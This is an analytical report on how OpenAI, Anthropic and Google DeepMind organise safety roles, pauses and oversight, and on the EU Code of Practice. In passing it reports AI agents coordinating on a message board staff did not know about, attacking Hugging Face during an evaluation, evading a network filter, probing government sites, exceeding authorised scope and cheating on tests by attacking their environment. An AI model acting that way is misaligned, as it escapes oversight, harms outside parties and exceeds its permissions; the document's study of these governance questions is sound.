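In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams by area, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) published both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

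The two sides largely agree on how OpenAI has organised the work, but disagree on whether specialists who belong to different teams and report to the same head of safety still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the change.

The role's effectiveness depends more on who now combines the specialists' findings. A model that is slightly below the cybersecurity threshold but also good at automating research could be more dangerous than either specialist's report suggests. Under OpenAI's first framework in 2023, the Preparedness team combined such evidence and reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version no longer names a team for this task. Jain or the advisory group could do it, but Constantin argues that no single team now has a complete view. OpenAI's reply also left Scandinaro's position unclear. He was still Head of Preparedness in July, but the reply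 mentions only Jain.

### The argument over integration

In a memo to staff explaining the July reorganisation, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

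His argument is plausible. Suppose a research team plans to train a model on tasks that require internet access. A safety researcher on the team can ask for an isolated network before training starts, when the change may take a few days. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can only recommend repairs or a delay, because the risky training has already happened. Responsible-AI staff at other companies also found that product teams accepted suggestions more easily during the design stage.

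If a safety researcher wants to stop a run for a month and the researchers refuse, the objection goes to Glaese, who now leads both research and safety. The case against integration is that a separate head of safety could take the dispute to the chief executive as an equal of the head of research. Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, so Heidecke's teams may not have had a separate line to the chief executive before July either.

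The attack on the AI company Hugging Face is a poor test of the new structure because the failure began under the old one. The press reported the reorganisation on 10 July 2026, and OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the agents had already been collaborating for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

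The incident supports Mark Chen's view that safety staff need to be involved early. The agents did their damage during testing, so a review before launch would have come too late. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had monitored the work it considered most risky, but not all training and testing in which models used tools. Someone who knew the research environment well might have noticed the gap. Alternatively, safety staff may have noticed it and asked for full monitoring, and researchers may have refused because of the cost. In that case, the problem would have been a lack of authority, which moving the staff into research would not solve. The public accounts do not show which of these happened.

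The events of August give some support to integration. Glaese publicly defended a disruptive pause in research, saying that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs met the new security requirements, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An executive with a dual role can evidently impose delays on her own researchers. But the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also defended the pause, so there is no sign that she had to overrule research leaders. The critics' objection concerns cases where safety staff want a pause and research leaders do not, and no such case at OpenAI has become public since the merger.

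OpenAI could have both early involvement and independence if safety researchers worked inside research teams but had the right to take objections to someone outside research. The Safety Advisory Group could hear those objections, but it would not be independent of research if most of its members report to Glaese or other research leaders. OpenAI did not name the members in the framework.

### The pauses of July and August

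After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped or delayed several kinds of work.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face attack |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Internal tests of Astra's hacking ability |
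| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The attack and the first results on Astra |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same two developments |
| September | Training and testing of its most capable models | New incidents with AI agents |
| Reported 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal alignment tests |

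In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Problems are likely because the model can learn to get the reward in a way nobody intended.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded "last night", based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter controls and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

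This restriction was real, but weaker than the framework requires if read literally. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August it halted only part of the work. In OpenAI's defense, the model had not yet received a definite Critical rating, and the company specified stricter controls at the same time. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model came this far, and it had not done so. It therefore had to work out what a Critical model required when it already had one that might qualify and its researchers were waiting to resume work.

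OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many Astra tasks were still on hold on 18 August, and that the company gave priority to moving safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environment. OpenAI also introduced a rule for alarms during training and tests. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

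This is the closest thing ordinary safety staff at OpenAI have to a right to delay. The activity stops unless someone can show that it is harmless, so the staff do not have to prove danger to a sceptical manager. But the right belongs jointly to three teams, and OpenAI has not explained what happens if the research team calls an alert harmless and the safety team disagrees. An activity could also continue for about an hour after the monitors first detect something.

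The new rules are harder to dismiss as symbolic because they require substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security changes.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. AFP reported that the company began releasing the model two days later, with tighter limits on its hacking abilities. The release shows that a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not prohibit release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes another example from November, a specialised hacking model that OpenAI offered first to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend to more within weeks.

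OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so it is hard to say how much the August pause delayed it. The large training run is better evidence, because OpenAI had planned it, held it back and restarted it only after introducing new safety and security requirements.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", and one of its arguments for releasing the model was that it stayed within limits. The company had built tests in which a model could cheat on very hard hacking tasks by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did.

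The next version did worse on the same kind of behaviour. On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, discusses the company's decision to hold the model back.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of effective safety work than the August pause. OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following month and gave up the launch, reportedly because of a test result. With Astra, the company had continued much of the work and released the model after improving its safeguards. A company that used alignment tests only for show would have had little reason to cancel a launch because of one.

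However, the decision came during another safety crisis. OpenAI had just paused the training and testing of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that evaded a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been unusually hard to defend that week. In a quieter month, the same test result might have led to a release with extra monitoring.

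### Who took the decisions?

Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated should have made the decision, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened. Its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September used "we" throughout and mentioned neither the group nor the board's committee. Pachocki and Glaese explained the August measures to the press, but they may not have been the ones who decided on them.

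The government does not seem to have ordered the August delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Even less evidence is available for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's November account says the Safety Advisory Group may review risk decisions, under the oversight of the board's committee, but this does not establish whether the group reviewed the Astra decision or what it recommended.

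What OpenAI has published fits three accounts of why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and each leads to a different judgment of the safety roles. If the group recommended shelving the model and Altman agreed, then the group's advice can change a major decision. If research leaders saw the test results and withdrew the model themselves, the tests were effective but the group may have been unnecessary. If the board's committee threatened to use its power to halt the release, the agreements with the attorneys general were decisive.

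The public record supports the conclusion that the tests and thresholds affected decisions. OpenAI defined a Critical cybersecurity capability in April 2025 and used the same definition 16 months later, when it was inconvenient. Someone ran the evaluations, and someone in authority accepted an unwelcome result. Safety staff probably did much of this work, but crediting a particular role would require comparing the recommendation with the decision. OpenAI already keeps records of the group's reasoning, so it could publish a short account of both without revealing technical secrets.

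### Would OpenAI have paused without the incidents?

Forlini reports that OpenAI first paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns in August 2026. The pause came more than two and a half years after the first framework and about a month after the company's agents had attacked another firm. OpenAI may have acted only because of the public embarrassment, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

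The evidence is mixed. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to harden its training infrastructure, and it introduced its first restrictions in July, immediately after the attack. The incident was clearly a major cause of these measures. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring", yet OpenAI extended its monitoring to all the relevant training and tests only after the attack. Whatever safety staff had advised before July, it had not led OpenAI to extend monitoring this far.

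The restrictions on Astra itself are easier to explain without the attack. According to OpenAI, Astra took no part in it, and the model's test results would have triggered the framework's rules anyway. No earlier OpenAI model had reached the Critical level, so the lack of earlier pauses does not show that the company had ignored those rules. The attack may still have made managers more willing to apply them strictly. A result that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability leaves room for judgement, and without the attack OpenAI might have asked for another month of tests before restricting Astra.

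Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, doubts that rules alone can make up for the pace of work. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued in an Atlantic essay that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

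Mark Chen partly agrees with Robinson about the problem. His memo also described faster training and shorter release cycles as a strain on safety work, but his solution was to coordinate safety and research more closely. Better coordination may help staff use their time well, but if a release leaves them one week for tests that need three, they are still two weeks short. The pauses of August and September gave them some of the extra time they needed.

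According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, published around the start of December 2026, OpenAI said it had paused in September for safety, despite losing ground to competitors. The company called for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies do not fall behind commercially. Until competitors accept such a rule, anyone at OpenAI who recommends another pause will have to persuade a chief executive who knows that the last one set the company back.

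## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Google DeepMind's safety councils

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides. At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer shares in the decision. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on committees led by senior managers.

### The officer's duties and powers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is the company's safety framework. It makes the officer responsible for implementing the policy and lists six duties:

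- propose changes to the policy when needed
- approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- check major contracts for consistency with the policy
- oversee the policy's implementation, including whether it gets enough resources
- receive and address reports that someone may have broken the policy
- decide how to interpret the policy in unclear cases

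The officer's main power concerns the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Company specialists draft an assessment of the models' dangers, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans may go ahead. The policy seems to require both to agree, which would let the officer block a plan by withholding approval. However, it has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and an outsider can't tell whether the chief executive could proceed alone.

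The chief executive and the officer normally approve a report on their own, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, according to Anthropic (2026), which announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. For example, if a new model could help someone make a weapon, the two executives could not approve it alone on the grounds that a rival's model could do the same.

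Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect people who report, and to update the board every quarter. It must promptly tell the board about a confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional.

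About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers are not meant to judge outcomes, so they could confirm that the officer approved every Risk Report, but not that this made any model safer.

The policy leaves out several of the formal conditions. It sets no working time for the officer and reserves no staff, money or compute for the post. It has no rule on who appoints the officer, how long they serve or who may remove them. It protects people who report breaches from retaliation, but this may not cover an officer who only refuses to approve a model.

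### What version 3.0 changed

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Later versions were somewhat more flexible. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, if a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

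Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and its replacement as a more flexible response. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had been appointed Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 to oversee the pledge, and he publicly defended giving it up. He told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

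Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit openly that it would not keep its promise, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future agreements harder. The officer could have cited the old pledge to a chief executive who wanted to continue without the required safeguards, but under the new policy has to argue that the risk is too great.

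The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some cases. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. These conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often not know enough.

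Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the policy on its website and in the policy's own changelog. The table shows the changes since February 2026 that matter most for who decides and who checks.

| Version | In force from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause; adds Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still pause when the policy does not require it |
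| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises when Anthropic must publish an extra analysis of a single model |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to show the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The trust gained more from these changes than the officer did. The officer's general mandate became narrower on paper, from reducing catastrophic risk to implementing the policy. An officer who thinks the policy is too weak can propose a change, but only the board can approve it, in consultation with the trust.

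### A co-founder as safety officer

Both people known to have held the post are co-founders who also had another senior job. Sam McCandlish was the first, and had become chief technology officer by the time he handed over the role. Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024, according to the announcement *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2026 policy does not name the officer.

Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) describes McCandlish as responsible for preparing ever larger models. It credits Kaplan with helping to discover scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data, and with developing Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. As chief science officer, Kaplan has responsibilities that include research, model evaluation and reducing risks.

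This background helps, because a chief scientist knows about training plans long before a compliance officer would and can tell whether a test was too easy. Few people at Anthropic could overrule him. The company's seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on many shareholder matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). That makes a co-founder hard to dismiss for an unwelcome objection, although no rule protects the post. A future officer who was not a co-founder would have the same written powers but much less job security.

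On the other hand, Kaplan approves models that his own research helped to create. A company in the European Union could hardly appoint someone in his position as its data protection officer. He also has an interest in the success of the company, whose expected valuation The Standard put at 1.5 trillion dollars in October 2026. Like a bank risk officer, an officer with a stake in the company can gain from allowing risks, even if he is sincere.

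The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is also a co-founder, so the people who jointly approve a Risk Report have much the same interests, and independent oversight has to come from elsewhere. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust can elect and remove most directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's plan to sell shares to the public, concludes that the founders could overrule the trust if employees supported them.

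I think Anthropic would do better to keep a senior scientist in charge of implementing the policy and give the power of approval to someone who does not build models. That person would need direct access to the board, since they would lack a co-founder's standing.

### Google DeepMind's two councils

Google DeepMind divides this work between two internal councils. In April 2025 it described the Responsibility and Safety Council as a review group co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led the company's work on responsibility. The council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI principles and advises the teams involved. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which studies the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. The description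 lists the councils' leaders but not their other members.

Google DeepMind's safety framework gives the councils a part in decisions about dangerous capabilities. The February 2025 version defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and earlier alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may be approaching those levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan. Governance bodies "such as" the two councils or Google's Trust and Compliance Council then review and approve it. The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how the company is carrying out the framework.

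The councils seem able to block a release. Under the same framework, a model at a critical level can become generally available only after the appropriate governance body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google's 2024 technical report on its Gemini 1.5 models more directly described the Responsibility and Safety Council as reviewing test results before a launch to make release decisions, which presumably include refusals.

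However, the words "such as" make it unclear who holds this power. If three councils may approve a plan, nobody outside Google knows which one did, or whether a team turned down by one could go to another. The 2025 framework also doesn't specify whether Google's top management can overrule a council. Anthropic's policy does identify the two posts whose holders are answerable for a decision.

Google DeepMind's councils have the same dual-role problem as Anthropic's officer, though in a weaker form. The chief operating officer helps run the business whose products the council reviews, but she shares the chair with someone whose main job is responsibility. A committee can also keep working when a member leaves, but each member can assume that a colleague has read the difficult material.

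### Seeing decisions in time

Anthropic's officer almost certainly learns of plans early, if only through their main job. The Risk Reports can come later, because a model can enter use between two reports, and Anthropic then has to explain the decision in the next one. If a model Anthropic uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this. Staff or other AI systems may already have been working with the model for weeks.

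Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment. By November the company had added a waiting period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that reproduces a post by Amodei. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. This gives reviewers a short but fixed period to study the model before Anthropic uses it to build its successor. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

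Google DeepMind's council can also see work early because it reviews research projects as well as finished products. In September 2025 the company extended its safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments. The councils' workload has grown. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. That left an average of just over a week per model, and it's unclear whether a council examined each one separately.

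### Late reports and small lapses

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which summarises a model's tests and limits. It published a short card in mid-April and fuller results later. Google had called the first release experimental and argued that it did not yet need a card. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking an international safety commitment.

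Google's distinction makes sense for a trial with a few hundred selected testers, but much less sense for a model that the public could use, because a label does not make a dangerous capability harmless. The delay does not show that the Responsibility and Safety Council skipped its review. The tests may have been complete and only the publication late, but without the card, nobody outside the company could tell.

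Anthropic disclosed its own lapses in October 2024, after reviewing the first year of its policy. Anthropic described four of them:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tests for autonomous work, although one reading of the policy required it to change the policy first.
- Some tests omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
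- In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin for future growth that the policy mentioned.

The company considered the risk from all four minimal, which is plausible for a three-day delay. The third is more worrying because a model that performs below its ability in a test looks safer than it is.

Anthropic responded partly by changing the rules. It extended the interval between tests to six months, resolved the ambiguity about replacing tests and dropped the fixed margin. It also began to track missing techniques systematically. Anthropic had reasons for changing the rules, since short deadlines had led to rushed tests and nobody could measure the margin reliably. But the officer both oversees compliance and proposes policy changes, and so can end a breach by proposing an easier rule. The board must approve the change, which provides some protection.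 Anthropic's account uses "we" throughout and does not separate what McCandlish, then the officer, did from what the company did.

### Has either changed a decision?

One of the officer's most difficult tasks is to interpret the threshold for automated research. The threshold applies if AI progress is at least twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In the policy's example, a developer's compute and the efficiency of its methods each triple every year, which together amount to ninefold growth. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth in one year, the same as two ordinary years of growth (9 × 9).

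In July 2026 Anthropic revised this rule to settle whether AI tools cross the threshold when they only offset a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut yearly growth from ninefold to threefold, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, since threefold growth takes two years to reach ninefold. Under the revised rule, this does not cross the threshold, because progress is no faster than it used to be.

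The revision took effect a week before 15 July, the date used for an outside review of Anthropic's models. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of that date were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that, according to a document from the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. As he writes, both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress.

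The difference affects whether Anthropic must obtain an outside review. It must do so if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. If the company has met the threshold but no single model has, Anthropic could argue that the review is not yet required. The officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, so it would be useful to know what the officer decided and why.

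Anthropic also stopped or delayed work in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. In November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker, he said no incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. Anthropic also paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better.

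The six-week delay is stronger evidence than the August pause that safety concerns affect decisions. The August pause followed a public embarrassment, like OpenAI's. Anthropic chose the later delay in a race where, by Amodei's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so the delay weakens the view that the company would never slow down without the pledge. But without the pledge, the decision depended on the people in charge.

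The officer's part in either case is unclear. Amodei explained the delay himself, and as chief executive he could have ordered it without the officer's advice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This describes his own intentions and gives the officer no additional power.

Google DeepMind's framework has had an effect in one documented case. In 2025, the company reported that it had tested more often and sped up work on safeguards after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Under the framework, a council or similar body should have approved this plan. The model remained available, which the rules allowed because an alert threshold is only an early warning. A case in which a council refused or delayed a launch would be better evidence, but Google has published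 no minutes that would reveal one.

### Resources

Neither company has promised its safety body a specific amount of resources. Anthropic's policy still gives no figure for "sufficient" resources, but it requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals and report whether it has achieved them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had achieved two, including the launch of several ambitious security research projects. Outsiders can check such goals more easily than a vague promise of resources. But the goals are not firm commitments, and launching a project is much easier than finishing it.

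The largest known transfer of staff came in the summer of 2026. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who normally trained new models worked on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

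This took a lot of engineers' time, and the criteria made it harder to cut the effort short for the sake of a late product. Not all of it was safety work in the policy's sense, since reliability also means keeping a popular service running. The transfer was also temporary, so it gave the officer no permanent staff. The officer's duty to oversee resources would look much more substantial if the officer had asked for these engineers, but Anthropic has not disclosed who proposed the move.

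There is even less to assess at Google DeepMind, because its 2025 framework does not assign the safety councils any working time, staff or budget. Their leaders can probably obtain staff through their main jobs, but a chief operating officer who reviews launches on top of her other work is as short of time as a UN focal point with a full workload, even though she has far more power.

### People who object

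Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. In a letter he posted on X, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also wrote that he was glad to have done some of his work there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had put into use, and that he hoped to study poetry.

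In his letter, Sharma did not describe a decision he had opposed or a complaint the officer had ignored, although some readers connected the letter with the end of the pledge to pause, which happened around the same time. The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt commercial or competitive pressure, but not that Anthropic punishes objections.

Anthropic's written protections for critics are stronger than OpenAI's were when Leike left. It promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. In February 2026 it widened its internal reporting channels and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might breach the policy. The board receives regular updates on formal reports. Anthropic could help outsiders judge the system by publishing how many reports it receives and how many it confirms.

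Neither known holder of the officer's role has publicly described overruling a colleague or being overruled. McCandlish gave up the role in 2024, but this does not seem to have been a punishment. In November 2026 he wrote that he led much of Anthropic's safety work, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also defended the company's decision to redact much of METR's findings on the speed of the company's research, while accepting that the redactions made the findings harder for others to check.

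Google DeepMind's published rules do not show how it treats objectors. They do not specify whether the councils vote, record dissent, or allow a member who opposes a launch to take the matter to Google's board.

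## Laws and pledges that require safety roles at AI developers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote the rules for their own safety bodies and can change them. Since 2025, the European Union, several American states and the White House have also issued documents on how AI developers should organise safety work. Most of these documents describe duties that somebody in the company must perform, but are much less specific about the rank, time and money that person should have.

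### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies often use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published the current version in 2020.

The managers whose work creates the risk form the first line. At an AI developer, they include the head of research, who decides which models to train and must keep the training safe. Specialists such as a chief risk officer form the second line. They set standards, help managers meet them and check whether the managers do. Internal auditors form the third line. They examine everyone else's work and report to the board, so they should not examine safeguards they designed.

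Suppose a new model may be able to help with cyberattacks. The head of research has to test it and restrict it if necessary, and the risk officer judges whether the tests were hard enough. Months later, an auditor checks whether the risk officer saw the results before the company announced the launch, and whether anyone acted on her comments.

Managers remain responsible for the risks they create even when a specialist monitors those risks. This should discourage them from leaving the risks to the specialist, as managers at some banks seem to have done.

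### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from such models. In July 2025, the EU published a code, written by independent experts, to help them comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but providers that follow the Code can use it to show they comply with the Act.

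Commitment 8 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, closely follows the three lines model. It describes four responsibilities and who should have them:

- *Oversight* belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee, or to another independent body.
- *Ownership* of the risk belongs to executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or the head of product.
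- *Support and monitoring*, which includes risk assessments, belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer.
- *Assurance*, which means telling the board whether the whole system is adequate, belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit.

The Code requires the person who monitors the risk to belong to the company's executive management, and that person "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may produce the risk. This is the most exact rule on safety roles in any of these texts, and it forbids the most common dual role at AI developers. Mia Glaese, for example, leads both research and safety at OpenAI. Under the Code she could own the risk, but OpenAI would need another executive to monitor it. Anthropic would have a similar problem if it counted its Responsible Scaling Officer as the monitor, because both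 people known to have held that post also had senior technical jobs. Either company may have assigned the monitoring to somebody else.

Under the Code, a signatory that follows the four-part division "as appropriate" is presumed to have defined responsibilities clearly enough, but it may also divide them in another way that suits its structure. Smaller companies need only one executive assigned to support and monitor risk management, and the Code does not expressly bar that person from running research.

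Signatories of the Code promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of people, money, "access to information and knowledge" and compute. Unlike the GDPR's rule on data protection officers, the Code mentions compute, so a regulator could ask how the board checked that a safety team had enough of it. But the Code sets no amounts and requires only that resources be "appropriate" for the risks.

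The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practices are the ones providers accept as the best available. If several developers gave their safety staff enough compute to test a model repeatedly during training, a competitor would find it harder to defend testing only once, before release. But the definition could also keep the standard low if all developers spent too little on safety.

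The Code does not set working time for the monitoring executive or give that person a veto. Its protection for people who object is also weak. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code lists possible signs of one, including that staff can challenge decisions and that the company does not retaliate against people who give information about systemic risks to the authorities. These are only examples, so a safety researcher who lost her job after objecting in a meeting could not rely on them as she could on a clear ban on retaliation.

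Another example that would be easy for a company to adopt is an anonymous staff survey on whether people feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. A sharp fall in the results after a reorganisation would be a useful warning to the board, though the survey itself would not protect anyone.

The Code's rules on records may help more. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can account for them if asked by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. A decision to overrule the monitoring executive would surely count. But signatories need not keep this information in one place and may compile it after a request, which makes it easier to leave out unfavorable records.

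### Who signed, and what the regulator has asked

The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta rejected the Code, according to Outlook Business (2025).

The rules on roles are in the Code, not the Act, so they don't bind a provider that refuses to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a provider must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta, which refused to sign, must therefore control systemic risk but doesn't have to appoint a separate executive to monitor it if it can show that another arrangement works. xAI has accepted the Code's rules on roles, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there in 2026. The AI Office could quickly settle whether xAI has one by asking the company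 who monitors the risk and how many people work for that person.

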